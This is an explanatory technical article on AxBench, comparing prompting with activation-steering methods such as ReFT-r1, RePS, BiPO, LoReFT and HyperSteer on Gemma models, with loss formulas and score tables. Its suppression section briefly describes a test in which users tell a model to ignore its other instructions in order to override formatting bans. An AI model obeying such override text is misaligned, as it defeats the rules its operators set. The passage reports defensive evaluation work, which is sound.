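# How much of prompting's advantage over activation steering have trained methods closed?

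## The AxBench test and the gap it found in January 2025

Activation steering controls a language model by changing the numbers it computes while it runs, without changing its weights. Two older methods are prompting, which asks for the wanted behaviour in words, and fine-tuning, which trains the model's weights further on examples of that behaviour. Interpretability researchers, who study how these models work internally, took up activation steering because it seemed to offer quicker and more targeted control than either. But the field had no common test, so nobody could say which approach worked best.

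In January 2025, a team based mainly at Stanford released *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which compared more than ten ways of making a model work a given concept into its answers. It tested hundreds of concepts on two open models from Google, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, which have roughly two and nine billion weights. On average, a plain written prompt scored highest. The team's own new steering method, ReFT-r1, reached about three fifths of the prompt's score. Sparse autoencoders, an interpretability tool that many people had high hopes for, reached less than a fifth. The paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICML that July. Several papers on trained steering methods have since reported a narrower gap on the benchmark, and some report scores above the prompt's.

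### What steering changes inside a model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers and Gemma-2-9B has 42. At every layer, the model holds a list of a few thousand numbers for each token, called activations. Each layer computes something from these numbers and adds the result back to them. After the last layer, the final token's activations determine which token is likely to come next.

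Some of those numbers represent what the text is about. The best-known demonstration is Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*. Researchers had found a combination of neurons in the model Claude 3 Sonnet that became active whenever the text mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge or a picture showed it. They turned that combination up, without retraining the model, and put the altered version online for 24 hours. It brought up the bridge even when the prompt hadn't mentioned it. When a user wanted ideas for spending $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When Willison (2024, *Golden Gate Claude*) asked it for pelican names that May, its first suggestion was "Golden Gate".

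In its simplest form the technique is one addition. Let h be the activations for one token at one layer, and let w be a list of the same length that stands for the bridge. Steering replaces h with

h + α·w

at every token. The list w is the steering vector, and the number α is the steering factor, which sets the strength. With α at zero nothing happens. A small α may bring in a stray mention of fog or suspension cables. A large one swamps everything else the activations were carrying, and the answer falls apart: Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, saw conventionally trained vectors produce repeated tokens and short phrases when they set the factor too high.

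AxBench tests concept steering, which means working a named concept into an answer while still following the user's instruction. If the concept is the Golden Gate Bridge and the user requests a pasta recipe, the answer should be a pasta recipe that mentions the bridge. Golden Gate Claude would not have done especially well on AxBench, because the task requires both.

Two heavier methods also appear in the benchmark. LoRA changes the weights. It freezes each of the large weight matrices W that it targets, and it trains two thin matrices A and B whose product it adds on top:

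W + α·A·Bᵀ

The rank is the number of columns in A and B. AxBench used rank 4, so A and B have very few trainable numbers compared with W. To make the model mention the bridge, one trains A and B on answers that mention it until the altered model does so unprompted.

LoReFT leaves the weights alone and learns an edit to the activations:

h + α·(h·W₁ + b − h·W₂)·W₂ᵀ

Here h·W₂ measures where the activations are along four learned directions, and h·W₁ + b computes where they should be. With α at 1, the edit moves h to that target and changes nothing outside those four directions. The size and direction of the change therefore depend on h, whereas a steering vector makes the same change at every token. LoReFT also edits activations only at prompt tokens, in this setup the first five and the last five, and the model then writes its answer with no further editing.

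By a strict definition, LoReFT is activation steering because it doesn't change the model's weights. AxBench instead classifies it as fine-tuning, along with LoRA, so ReFT-r1 counts as the best steering method. This choice affects the size of the gap between prompting and steering, as the scores below show.

### The concepts and the training examples

AxBench took its list of concepts from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of many thousands. A language model then labels each direction based on texts that activate it. The Concept500 set has 500 of these labels for each of four layers: layers 10 and 20 of the 2B model, and layers 20 and 31 of the 9B model. A larger set, Concept16k, covers about 16,000 concepts and is for methods that need to learn from many concepts at once.

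Some labels, such as "Terms related to online gambling and casinos", are easy to picture in an answer. Others are not, such as "Specific names and geographical locations, particularly related to legal cases or contexts", and some concern code or mathematics. Because the four lists of concepts differ, "layer 20" refers to both the layer where a steering vector acts and the 500 concepts it had to bring out. For a prompt, which doesn't act on a layer, it refers only to the list of concepts.

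GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the benchmark's 144 training examples for each concept. Half are answers that contain the concept, and the other half are answers that avoid it. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reuses the AxBench templates and prints them in full. The templates instruct the model to include elements related to the concept "even if the overall meaning is not fully coherent", and to avoid copying words from the label where possible. The results can be strange. In one example, the instruction is to name some of the minor houses in *A Song of Ice and Fire* and the concept is online gambling, so the answer compares House Tarly to a solid table-game strategy and House Martell to a slot machine. According to the benchmark's code repository, Stanford NLP's *AxBench*, generating a dataset costs less than a cent per concept.

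These pairs are deliberately mismatched. An instruction about fantasy novels gives the model no reason to mention roulette, so any mention of roulette in the answer comes from the steering.

### Two ways to get a vector from 144 examples

The cheapest way is to subtract. Difference-in-means runs all the examples through the model and averages the activations at the chosen layer, separately for the texts with the concept and the texts without it. The steering vector is the difference:

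w = mean(h in texts with the concept) − mean(h in texts without it)

There is no training loop. The drawback is that w captures any average difference between the two sets. If answers that had to mention the bridge also tend to sound strained, w will capture some of that strained tone.

ReFT-r1 trains w, and it trains one direction to do two jobs: to detect the concept in a text, and to bring the concept out in an answer. (AxBench scores detection separately, and difference-in-means does very well there.) For each token i the method first computes a detection score,

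aᵢ = max(0, hᵢ · w)

which is the dot product of the activations and the vector, with negative values cut to zero. It then takes the k highest detection scores in the text, averages them to get a single number ā, and adds that much of w at every token:

hᵢ → hᵢ + ā·w

Finally, training adjusts w to make the following sum as small as possible:

−Σₜ log p(xₜ | earlier tokens, edited activations) + λ·Σ aᵢ (over tokens outside the top k)

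The first part is the ordinary loss for training a language model, which falls when the edited model finds the training text more probable. On a text about the bridge, the loss falls if w gives high detection scores and adding w makes talk of bridges more likely, but on a text without the bridge, a high detection score makes the model talk about bridges anyway, and the loss rises. The second part is a penalty, weighted by λ, that pushes down the detection scores of all but the top k tokens, so that w responds only to a few relevant words. In their own run of the method, Yang and colleagues set k to 8 and λ to 0.005.

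After training, ReFT-r1 doesn't use the detector to steer. The person running the model picks a factor α, and the method adds α·w at every token, as in the simple formula. At that stage, ReFT-r1 and difference-in-means differ only in the direction they add.

### Choosing the factor and rating the answers

AxBench tests a method on held-in concepts, which were included in its training, using instructions that were not. The original benchmark did not put its steering vectors through the harder test of held-out concepts, which are absent from training.

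For each concept, the benchmark draws 10 instructions from AlpacaEval, a public collection of open-ended requests for chat models. The model answers each instruction at 14 steering factors. For ReFT-r1 and similar methods, Yang and colleagues list factors from 0.2 to 2 in steps of 0.2, then 2.5, 3, 4 and 5. Each answer is limited to 128 tokens, or about a hundred words. This produces 140 answers per concept, and 70,000 for one method at one layer.

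AxBench uses five of the ten instructions to choose the factor with the highest mean score and the other five to compute the method's final score. Without this split, luck could inflate the final score, since the best of 14 noisy averages is usually higher than that factor's true average.

The split removes the benefit of a lucky choice of factor, but it leaves steering at a disadvantage because each factor is judged on only five answers. If one answer drops from the top score of 2 to 0, the mean falls by 0.4, so the wrong factor will sometimes get chosen and then do poorly on the remaining instructions. The prompt baseline, in which a language model writes a steering prompt for the concept and the benchmark places it before the instruction, has no factor to choose. I expect this disadvantage to be small compared with the gaps on the 9B model, but I wouldn't treat a difference of a few hundredths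 as exact.

The judge, normally GPT-4o-mini, gives each answer three ratings of 0, 1 or 2. They cover whether the concept is present, regardless of the text's grammar or logic; whether the answer relates to the instruction; and whether the text reads fluently. The AxBench team checked GPT-4o-mini's ratings against those of five people. The instruction rating is lenient because the judge is told to consider only whether the answer is related "in terms of topic", regardless of how informative it is. For example, if the instruction asks for a recipe and the concept is bridges, a fluent recipe that mentions a bridge can get full marks even if its cooking times are impossible.

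### Working out the overall score

The overall score of one answer is the harmonic mean of its three ratings:

overall = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

If any rating is 0, the overall score is 0.

An answer that barely hints at the bridge but is on topic and fluent might be rated 1, 2 and 2. The reciprocals are 1, ½ and ½, which sum to 2, so the harmonic mean is 3 divided by 2, or 1.5. An answer that is full of the bridge but drifts from the question and reads awkwardly might be rated 2, 1 and 1. Its reciprocals sum to 2.5, so it scores 1.2. An ordinary mean would give 1.67 and 1.33, so the harmonic mean is somewhat harsher on weak spots. It is much harsher on failures, because a single 0 makes the whole score 0. An otherwise flawless answer with no trace of the bridge gets 0, and so does gibberish about bridges.

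With ratings this coarse, an answer can only score 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. Any answer that doesn't score 0 scores at least 1, so a published average of 0.7 means that at least 30% of the method's answers scored 0.

Methods with averages near 1 can behave in ways a user would find very different. A method averages 1 if it gives perfect answers half the time and fails completely the other half, or if every answer is mediocre in all three respects. It also averages 1 if it fails a third of the time and otherwise gives fluent, relevant answers with a faint hint of the concept, which score 1.5 each.

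Yang and colleagues tested two prompts on Gemma-2-9B, across 50 concepts with English instructions. The prompts raised the overall score by similar amounts but affected the instruction rating differently. A prompt written by a language model raised the concept rating by 1.08 and lowered the instruction rating by only 0.04, for an overall gain of 1.03. A fixed one-line prompt telling the model to include the concept raised the concept rating by 1.45 but lowered the instruction rating by 0.51, for an overall gain of 0.98.

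The benchmark takes the harmonic mean of each answer's three ratings, then averages the results across answers, so readers cannot calculate a method's overall score from the three average ratings in a paper. Suppose half of a method's answers get 2, 2, 2 and the other half get 0, 2, 2. The average ratings are 1, 2 and 2, whose harmonic mean is 1.5, but the method's overall score is 1.0.

### The first results

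These are the scores from the original paper, with the difference between the prompt and ReFT-r1 in the last row.

| Method | Average | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.894 | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
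| Difference-in-means | 0.239 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Prompt minus ReFT-r1 | 0.351 | 0.065 | 0.222 | 0.445 | 0.671 |

Prompting leads on average, but its score of 0.698 on the small model means that at least 30% of the prompted answers failed outright on one of the three ratings. The failure rate is at least 60% for ReFT-r1 at layer 31 of the 9B model, and above 80% for sparse autoencoders in every setting tested. A few other simple methods did even worse, with average scores between 0.098 and 0.157.

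The autoencoders' result was disappointing because the test's design favoured them. The concepts were their own labels, so each concept already had a matching direction in the dictionary. One explanation is that a label describes the texts that activate a direction, and amplifying that direction may not produce the same kind of text. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly rebut the result in *Steering LLMs?* by addressing this possible mismatch. They use a supervised procedure to select and label the directions, which brings autoencoders close to AxBench's LoRA score.

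The gap varied so much across the four columns that the average, 0.351, describes none of them well. ReFT-r1 reached 91% of the prompt's score at layer 10 of the 2B model but only 37% at layer 31 of the 9B model.

Model size accounts for much of that spread. From the 2B to the 9B model, prompting's average score rose from 0.71 to 1.07, while ReFT-r1's fell from 0.57 to 0.52. The gap widened mainly through prompting's improvement, presumably because the larger model is better at following odd requests. If this continued, steering methods would have to improve with each larger model to keep the gap from growing.

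Steering vectors also did worse when they were added at a later layer. On the 9B model, ReFT-r1 fell from 0.630 at layer 20 to 0.401 at layer 31, and difference-in-means lost half its score. The layer 31 concepts were apparently no harder, since the prompt scored practically the same on both lists of concepts (1.075 and 1.072). LoReFT, which acts at the same four layers in both cases, also barely changed. The vectors probably did worse at layer 31 because the model then has only 11 further layers in which to turn "bridge" into sentences, compared with 22 after layer 20. About a third of the 0.671 gap between the prompt and ReFT-r1 at layer 31 may therefore come from where ReFT-r1 had to act rather than how good its vector was.

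On the 2B model, LoReFT matched prompting, scoring 0.701 against 0.698 on one list and 0.722 against 0.731 on the other. If LoReFT counts as activation steering, there was no gap to close on that model in January 2025. On the 9B model, it trailed prompting by about 0.3 at both layers. This is a good reason to give more weight to results on the 9B model, and to check whether later methods beat LoReFT's scores there of 0.777 and 0.764 as well as ReFT-r1's lower ones.

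### The share of the gap closed

To compare later methods across models and layers, it helps to put their scores on a common scale. The natural choice is the share of the gap closed:

share = (method score − ReFT-r1 score) / (prompt score − ReFT-r1 score)

A method that equals ReFT-r1 closes 0% of the gap, one that equals the prompt closes 100%, and one that beats the prompt closes more than 100%. On the 9B model, for example, LoReFT closes 33% of the gap at layer 20 (0.147/0.445) and 54% at layer 31 (0.363/0.671). LoReFT's scores at the two layers are almost the same, but it closes more of the gap at layer 31 because ReFT-r1 scored so badly there.

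The formula gives misleading results when its denominator, the gap between the prompt and ReFT-r1, is tiny. Reference-free preference steering (RePS), a training method that Wu, Yu and colleagues introduced in May 2025, scored 0.756 with a steering vector at layer 10 of the 2B model. The prompt scored 0.698 and ReFT-r1 scored 0.633, so the share is 0.123/0.065, or 189%, even though RePS beat the prompt by only 0.058 on a scale that runs to 2.

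The 189% is also unstable. When Wu, Yu and colleagues repeated small tuning runs with identical settings, the best scores differed by up to 0.05, though an average over 500 concepts should be steadier. If ReFT-r1's score had been 0.05 higher, the gap would shrink to 0.015 and the share would rise to 487%, while a score 0.05 lower would reduce the share to 150%. The same shifts at layer 31 of the 9B model would move LoReFT's share only between 50% and 57%.

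Yang and colleagues faced a similar problem with their ratios, which compare the gain from steering under changed conditions with the gain under normal ones. They omit the ratio for any method whose normal gain is below 0.1. By that standard, the 0.065 gap at layer 10 of the 2B model is too small to divide by, so raw scores are the better guide there. The gaps in the other three columns are well above 0.1.

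Averaging the shares is risky for the same reason. LoReFT's four shares are 105%, 96%, 33% and 54%, with a mean of 72%, but its share is 56% when computed from the average scores in the table. The mean of the shares is higher because it weights the small gaps on the 2B model as heavily as the large ones on the 9B model.

Two methods' averages are not directly comparable when one lacks results for some columns. Stanford NLP's AxBench leaderboard ranks HyperSteer, a later method, first with an average of 0.917, ahead of prompting at 0.894. But HyperSteer's average covers only the two layer 20 columns, while prompting's covers all four. On those two columns, prompting averages 0.903, which reduces HyperSteer's lead from 0.023 to 0.014.

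## Reference-free preference steering (RePS), from 2B to 27B parameters

Wu and colleagues, several of whom also wrote AxBench, presented reference-free preference steering (RePS) at NeurIPS 2025. RePS changes only how w is trained, and steering still consists of adding α·w. At layer 20 of the 9B model, a RePS vector scored 0.892, compared with 0.630 for ReFT-r1 and 1.075 for the prompt.

### What the older losses missed

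In AxBench's training data, the answers with a concept and the answers without one respond to different instructions, so they don't form pairs. Wu and colleagues added an ordinary answer to each of the 72 instructions that had a concept answer. In one pair, the instruction is to explain what a fixed asset is in finance, and the concept is biochemical compounds. The concept answer compares a fixed asset to a protein structure and its role to an enzyme's. The ordinary answer is a textbook definition that mentions equipment, machinery and depreciation.

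The trained methods in the first AxBench results learned to reproduce the text they saw, without comparing a steered answer yᶜ with an ordinary answer y. The language-modelling loss, used in the first part of ReFT-r1's training, depends only on how probable yᶜ is. It doesn't separate the biochemistry from the rest of the answer, so a vector can lower the loss by making talk of enzymes more likely, but also by making talk of finance more likely or by picking up the strained style of the training answers. An ordinary answer to the same question also talks about finance, so a loss that compares the two answers does little to reward it. Wu and colleagues offer a more general reason for comparing answers. Chat models were trained on preferred and rejected answers, and a steering method may work better if it learns from the same kind of signal.

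Preference training for steering vectors existed before RePS. *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced bi-directional preference optimization (BiPO) because vectors computed by subtraction sometimes failed to change what a model went on to write. In one example, a question about buried gold ends with the answer "(A)", which stands for keeping the find secret. The model continued from there with a wealth-seeking vector added, but it advised against keeping the gold.

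BiPO therefore trains the vector on whole answers. It minimises

−log σ( d·β·[ log(p_d(yᶜ)/p(yᶜ)) − log(p_d(y)/p(y)) ] )

where p is the unsteered model's probability for an answer and p_d is the probability after adding d·w. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. At each training step, d is either 1 or −1 at random. With d at 1, the loss falls if adding the vector helps the steered answer more than the ordinary one. With d at −1, it falls if subtracting the vector does the reverse.

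This symmetry suits the traits that Cao and colleagues studied, such as seeking power, whose natural opposite is avoiding it. It suits AxBench less well, because a plain definition of a fixed asset isn't the opposite of a definition with biochemical content.

The division by p(yᶜ) and p(y) is probably a bigger problem. It makes BiPO reward any improvement over the unsteered model, even if the steered answer remains far less probable than the ordinary one. Suppose both answers are 100 tokens long, and the unsteered model gives the ordinary one a log-probability of −50 and the steered one −250. The loss starts at 0.69. If training moves these to −60 and −210, the square bracket comes to 50. With β at 0.1, the value in Wu and colleagues' runs, the loss falls to 0.007. That leaves training almost nothing to correct, although the ordinary answer is still far more probable. Wu and colleagues suspected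 that BiPO would fail at drastic changes like Golden Gate Claude's for a similar reason, because it keeps the steered model close to the original.

On AxBench, BiPO vectors scored 0.199 and 0.173 on the 2B model and 0.217 and 0.179 on the 9B model, no better overall than difference-in-means, which needs no training loop. The comparison was not quite even, though, because Wu and colleagues trained BiPO at a single steering factor of 1 and its competitors at many factors, which makes a large difference.

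They also cite a project on Google's Gemini as evidence that BiPO is less effective on production-sized models. In their summary of that project, Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja describe a different problem. BiPO vectors raised scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by more than 10% on an early version of Gemini 1.5. Prompting worked much better on the next version, much as it did on AxBench's 9B model compared with its 2B model. The vectors failed to beat prompting there, and the project ended.

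### The two halves of the RePS loss

RePS removes the division, so the steered model no longer has to stay near the original. The first half of its loss applies when the vector is switched on. Let p₊ be the model's probability for an answer with α·w added, and let |y| be the number of tokens in y. Then

Δ⁺ = β⁺·log p₊(yᶜ)/|yᶜ| − log p₊(y)/|y|

Dividing by length turns each term into an average per token, an idea RePS takes from SimPO, an existing method of preference training. The weight on the steered answer is

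β⁺ = max(log p(y) − log p(yᶜ), 1)

and it comes from the unsteered model. The less likely the steered answer was at the outset, the more it counts. "Reference-free" is therefore not quite literal, because the original model still sets this weight.

The second half applies when the concept is switched off. Instead of subtracting the vector, RePS erases it:

h → h − (max(0, h·w)/‖w‖²)·w

This removes whatever part of the activations points along w, and it leaves activations that point the other way untouched. The ordinary answer should now be the more probable one. With p₀ for the probability after erasing,

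Δ⁻ = β⁻·log p₀(y)/|y| − log p₀(yᶜ)/|yᶜ|

where β⁻ = max(log p(yᶜ) − log p(y), 1). This weight is usually 1, since the unsteered model rarely prefers the answer about enzymes. Training minimises the sum of the two halves:

−log σ(Δ⁺) − log σ(Δ⁻)

In the example above, β⁺ is 200. With log-probabilities of −60 and −210, where BiPO's loss had almost vanished, Δ⁺ is 200·(−2.1) + 0.6, or about −419. The first half of the RePS loss is then about 419, so training continues to push hard towards the steered answer.

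The same arithmetic suggests that the ordinary answer may affect the loss less than the word "preference" implies. It contributes 0.6 to Δ⁺, against −420 from the steered answer. When Δ⁺ is this negative, −log σ(Δ⁺) is nearly equal to −Δ⁺, so the first half of the loss is close to the old language-modelling loss with extra weight on the least likely answers. This depends on β⁺ using log-probabilities summed over the whole answer, as the formula is written. With averages per token, β⁺ would be 2 in this example, and the two answers' contributions would be much closer in size.

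Wu and colleagues' comparison of the finished vectors fits that reading. For the same concept, the RePS vector and the conventionally trained one pointed in similar directions and favoured similar output words. The two vectors behaved differently at excessive strength. In one example, the instruction was about herbs to dry and the concept was enjoyable experiences. At a factor of 40, the RePS vector produced garbled but recognisable phrases about joyous gatherings, whereas conventional vectors typically produce repeated tokens. The judge's fluency ratings still followed similar trends for both. Wu and colleagues leave the reason for RePS's advantage to further work.

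### Training at many strengths

Earlier methods did not vary the steering factor during training and chose its value afterwards. Wu and colleagues instead picked a new factor at random for each training step, using the even numbers from 2 to 20. At test time they tried those values plus 25, 30, 40 and 50.

The reason is mostly scale. Gemma's activation vectors have large magnitudes, which tend to increase at later layers. If the factor stays at 1 during training, w has to grow until it is large enough to make a difference. The vectors that Wu and colleagues trained had magnitudes of about 20 to 30, so they chose factors that would bring α·w to roughly the magnitude of the activations it is added to. The factor also multiplies the gradient, the signal used to adjust w, so a factor of 10 gives ten times the gradient for the same error. Random factors probably also make the later choice among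 14 strengths matter less, because w has to work at several strengths during training.

Scores varied far more between tuning runs when Wu and colleagues trained without sampling the steering factor. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) compare the average scores in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*. In the original AxBench tests, a vector trained with the language-modelling loss at a fixed factor of 1 scored 0.072 at layer 10 of the 2B model and 0.024 at layer 20 of the 9B model. With sampled factors, the same loss gives 0.663 and 0.788. Replacing that loss with RePS adds 0.093 and 0.104. Wu and colleagues also retuned the other training settings, so sampling may not account for all of the first increase, but the increase from RePS is clearly smaller.

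ReFT-r1 did reach 0.633 and 0.630 in those two tests without sampled factors. Its detection score probably supplied the missing scale.

### Scores against the prompt

Wu and colleagues also used factor sampling with the conventional loss, so the difference between the second and third rows below comes only from the change of loss.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
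|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| Vector, RePS | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 |
| Vector, language-modelling loss | 0.663 | 0.568 | 0.788 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Vector, BiPO | 0.199 | 0.173 | 0.217 | 0.179 |
| Share of the gap closed by RePS | gap too small | 44% | 59% | 33% |

RePS beats the prompt only at layer 10 of the 2B model, where prompting had little advantage. In the other three columns, it closes between a third and three fifths of the gap.

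Factor sampling and fresh tuning account for much of that progress. With them, the conventionally trained vector closes 27%, 36% and 27% of the gap in those three columns. RePS raises the figures to 44%, 59% and 33%. At layer 31 of the 9B model, the new loss accounts for only 0.044 points of the 0.223-point gain over ReFT-r1.

RePS did not fix the weakness of steering at late layers either. On the 9B model, its vector loses 0.268 between layer 20 and layer 31, slightly more than ReFT-r1 lost, and at layer 31 it is still well below the original LoReFT score of 0.764. Averaged over all four columns, the RePS vector scores 0.720, below LoReFT's 0.741 in January. Someone who wants to steer a model can usually choose the layer, so layer 20 better shows what RePS can do on the 9B model. There it beats LoReFT by 0.115 and trails the prompt by 0.183.

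The second half of the loss seems to contribute little to these scores. Bao and colleagues trained vectors with only a positive preference term and scored 0.769 at layer 10 of the 2B model and 0.886 at layer 20 of the 9B model, almost the same as full RePS. But they trained the steering factor too, so their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the second half. Wu and colleagues had tried training without the second half, but kept it after comparing results on their small tuning set.

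They also tried to improve the vector by learning a separate factor for each token, switching steering off after a set number of steps, and having another model analyze the failures and write new training examples. None of these made much difference. The extra examples cost a lot to produce, and the learned factors slowed down both training and use.

### Gemma-3 at 12B and 27B

Wu and colleagues then tested two larger models from Google's next generation, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B. The RePS vector scored 1.230 on the 12B model, where the prompt scored 1.486, and 1.269 on the 27B model, where the prompt scored 1.547.

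At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, the RePS vector reached 83% of the prompt's score, and on the two Gemma-3 models it reached 83% and 82%. These similar percentages don't show that the prompt's relative lead stays constant as models grow, because the test changed along with the models in three ways that affect the scores.

The concepts are 100 sampled from the 500 in the 9B layer 20 list, so the averages are noisier. The sample may also be easier or harder than the full list.

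The training data for Gemma-3 also improved. AxBench chooses training instructions by the type of concept, so a mathematical concept gets instructions from a set of school maths problems. The AlpacaEval test instructions aren't chosen this way, so a vector for a mathematical concept is trained on word problems and then tested on, say, a request for travel advice. A prompt needs no training examples, so this mismatch doesn't affect it. For Gemma-3, Wu and colleagues drew every training instruction from the general text pool, which should help the trained methods but not the prompt.

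Wu and colleagues raised the limit on answer length from 128 tokens to 768 so as not to underestimate prompting. When they tested prompted models at several lengths, scores rose with length for almost all of them, and the average was highest at 768. Longer answers may also raise the scores of steering vectors, because they leave more room for the concept to appear. In a side experiment, they removed the token that marks the end of an answer from the training data, and steering scores went up. They suspected that the judge prefers longer answers.

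The changes may have opposite effects on the gap between RePS and prompting. The old 9B scores may understate RePS, because its training data was poorly matched to the test, and they may understate the prompt, because the answers were cut short. Gemma-2-9B was not run under the new conditions, so we can't tell how much of the rise from 0.892 to 1.230 is due to the larger model. We also can't compute the share of the gap closed, because the paper reports no ReFT-r1 score for Gemma-3.

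The two Gemma-3 models have the same concepts, data and length limit. From 12B to 27B, the prompt's score rose by 0.061 and the RePS vector's by 0.039, so the gap widened from 0.256 to 0.278. With 100 concepts and one run of each, that change is too small to call a trend.

RePS's advantage over the conventional loss shrank to 0.011 on the 12B model and 0.041 on the 27B model. Wu and colleagues suggest that a more extensive search for training settings improved every method's scores. Model size alone is unlikely to be the cause, because Bao and colleagues found a larger gap on the 32B Qwen2.5 model, where RePS scored 0.947, the conventional loss 0.798, and prompting 1.060.

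In a blog post that July, *On representation steering*, Wu (2025) wrote that methods of this kind "have narrowed the gap" but "still lag prompting on AxBench". Wu also warned against defending steering vectors on the grounds that they require little computation. Wu estimated that a 100-token steering prompt adds 0.06% to the computation for each new token once the context reaches about 4,000 tokens. A vector adds even less, but few users would notice the difference.

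### LoRA and LoReFT with the same loss

RePS can also train LoRA and LoReFT. Neither has a single direction to erase, so the second half of the loss uses negative steering factors instead. Both methods again act at four layers, so for them the column headings refer only to the lists of concepts. The Gemma-3 columns use the changed test.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | 12B | 27B |
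|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
| Vector, RePS | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| LoRA, RePS | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.631 | 0.633 | 0.950 | 0.982 |
| LoReFT, RePS | 0.758 | 0.805 | 0.757 | 0.759 | 0.651 | 0.436 |

On the 2B model, LoRA and LoReFT beat the prompt on both lists by 0.06 to 0.10. This is a modest advance, since LoReFT had already matched the prompt on that model in January. On the 9B model, LoRA and LoReFT both score far below the prompt, and RePS-trained LoReFT scores slightly below the original LoReFT (0.777 and 0.764). On Gemma-3, the plain vector beats both methods by a wide margin, despite having by far the fewest trainable parameters.

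RePS doesn't always improve LoReFT. With the language-modelling loss, LoReFT scored 0.768 at layer 10 of the 2B model and 0.714 on the 12B model, both higher than with RePS. On the 27B model, LoReFT scored higher with RePS (0.436, against 0.129), but both scores are too low to count it as a working method there.

Poor training settings could explain a good part of this. Wu and colleagues say that a more exhaustive search might better show what LoRA and LoReFT can do, and their own settings support that caveat. The learning rate controls the size of each training step. LoRA's best learning rates on the 27B model were 0.005 and 0.001, but the search on the 9B model tried nothing below 0.04. They list no tuned settings for LoReFT on the 27B model because finding good ones would have taken too many runs.

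Bao and colleagues favour a different explanation, that LoReFT has more capacity than the task needs and learns accidental patterns from its 72 examples. On Gemma-2-2B, they found that even a rank-1 version could steer well on the training instructions and fail on new ones. But Wu and colleagues' rank-4 LoReFT did best against the prompt on that same model, so excess capacity can't fully explain the results. The low scores on larger models are weak evidence that LoRA and LoReFT get worse as models grow, and better evidence that a single vector is easier to train well.

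### Suppressing a concept

Subtracting a RePS vector can keep a concept out of an answer even when the user's request calls for it. Prompting did this better in all six settings, scoring 1.258 to RePS's 1.031 on the 27B model. RePS vectors beat conventional ones only on Gemma-3, even though half of the RePS loss trains for suppression. But RePS vectors clearly outperformed prompting when the user tried to override the ban. In tests by Wu and colleagues with 20 formatting and style rules, such as a ban on writing only in capitals, the user told the model to ignore its other instructions. On the 27B model, the RePS vector then scored 0.734, and the better of two prompt defences scored 0.275.

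## HyperSteer and FLAS on concepts never seen in training

A RePS vector brings out only one concept. Someone who has trained a vector for biochemical compounds and now wants one for Java interfaces needs 72 new answers that mention Java interfaces, a new training run and a new search for a good steering factor. A prompt only has to name the concept, because the model's training text included Java and its later training as a chat model taught it to follow instructions. A steering vector is a list of a few thousand numbers, which nobody can work out from the words "references to Java interfaces and their implementations".

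The prompt baseline needs one call to GPT-4o-mini per concept to write the steering prompt, but no examples.

AxBench's usual test favors trained methods over prompting, because they learn from 72 examples of each held-in concept, while prompting uses only the concept's label. On held-out concepts, both have only the label. An ordinary steering vector can't be tested this way, because it has to be learned from examples of the concept.

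A hypernetwork is a network that outputs the parameters of another model, and here its output is a steering vector. It is trained on thousands of concept descriptions, each with its own example answers. It can then produce a vector for a new description in a single pass, without examples. The vector's quality depends on how well the network has learned the general relation between descriptions and activations, rather than memorising the training concepts.

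### HyperSteer step by step

*HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, June 2025) trained hypernetworks on the roughly 16,000 concepts of Concept16k. Each hypernetwork was a copy of the Gemma-2 model it steered. Training changed the copy and left the steered model frozen. The best version dropped the copy's last few layers, keeping 22 of 26 for the 2B model and 34 of 42 for the 9B model.

The best version uses cross-attention, a standard way to use one set of activations when processing another. For example, the concept might be Java interfaces while the user wants a pasta recipe.

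1. The steered model processes the recipe request, and HyperSteer stores its activations at layer 20, one list of numbers per token.
2. The hypernetwork takes the concept description as its own input text. In each of its layers, the tokens of the description first exchange information with one another, as they would in any language model.
3. Each description token then computes a query, and the stored activations supply a key and a value for each token of the recipe request. The better a key matches the query, the more of its value the layer adds to the description token. In this way the description's activations come to carry information about recipes as well as Java.
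4. After the last layer, a small network converts the activations of the final description token into a vector Δ.
5. The steered model replaces h with h + Δ at layer 20, at every token, and writes its answer.

HyperSteer trains its hypernetwork with the ordinary language-modelling loss on AxBench's concept answers, backpropagating through the frozen model. It computes the steering vector Δ once for each instruction and uses it throughout the answer. A request for a recipe and a tax question therefore get different vectors for the same concept.

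Sun and colleagues also tried a version that receives only the concept description and another that receives the description and the instruction together as text. They steered at layer 20 of both models.

| Method | 2B, held-in | 2B, held-out | 9B, held-in | 9B, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |
| HyperSteer, cross-attention | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |
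| HyperSteer, instruction as text | 0.547 | 0.480 | 0.842 | 0.760 |
| HyperSteer, description only | 0.512 | 0.373 | 0.751 | 0.633 |
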